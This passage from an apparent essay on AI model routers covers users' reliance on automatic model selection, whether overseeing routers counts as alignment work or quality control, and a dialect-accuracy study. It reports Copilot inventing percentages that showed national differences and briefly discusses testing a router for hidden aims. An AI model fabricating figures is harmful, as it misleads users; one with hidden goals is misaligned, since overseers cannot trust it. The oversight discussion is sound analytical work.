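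Anuma's *The default effect* reports that only about 9% of active users on its AI platform used the model selector in July 2026. They sent an average of 16.9 messages each, compared with 4.3 for people who left it on automatic. Anuma interprets the rising use of automatic mode as growing trust, but inertia would produce much the same figures. The people who rely on the router completely also use the platform least and are probably the least likely to notice a bad choice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the router works.

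### Alignment work or quality control

Most of the measures above are ordinary engineering. Software teams sampled output, logged changes and prepared rollbacks long before anyone routed requests between language models, and a team could follow GitLab's plan without a theory of misaligned optimizers. A sceptic could add that calling this work alignment does harm if it leads people to assign it to specialists in AI deception, who might spend months looking for hidden goals in a classifier while nobody checks its results on questions about drug interactions.

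The reply is that quality control checks a product against its specification, and the specification itself may be wrong. The chat service's bandit, for example, was meeting its target better every month. Good engineers also question specifications, so for a router like that the two sides would do much the same work under different names. They differ on what testing the coding router needs, because ordinary quality control has no routine test for whether a product has acquired aims of its own.

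Too much scrutiny of routers takes time away from checking the models that write the answers, and Koul's study shows how large that mistake could be. On 279 factual questions, the strongest model was right 60.2% of the time in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. The length-based router also sent more of the non-standard versions to weaker models, but this had no significant effect on accuracy. For African American English, accuracy was 43.0% with the router's own choices and 42.3% when each question went to the model the router had chosen for its standard wording. The questions were short and similar in length, so the router's choices might reduce accuracy on a more varied workload. On this evidence, though, fixing only the router would have left almost all of the measured accuracy gap between dialects in place.

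A router can easily get the blame for a model's failure. The Decoder reported an experiment in which Adam Kucharski gave Copilot identical statements attributed to people from different countries. Copilot's keyword count was the same for every country, but it then invented percentages that showed national differences. The Decoder mainly blamed the automatic mode, which chooses the model. The router may well have chosen badly, but a model made up the percentages, and it would be just as likely to do so for someone who had selected it by hand.

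An assessor with limited time should therefore test the pool's models first. The harm bound depends on their failure rates, and if those rates are low, a router that only picks between the models may need no further scrutiny. The coding router should be tested along with them, because it is itself a language model that writes instructions.
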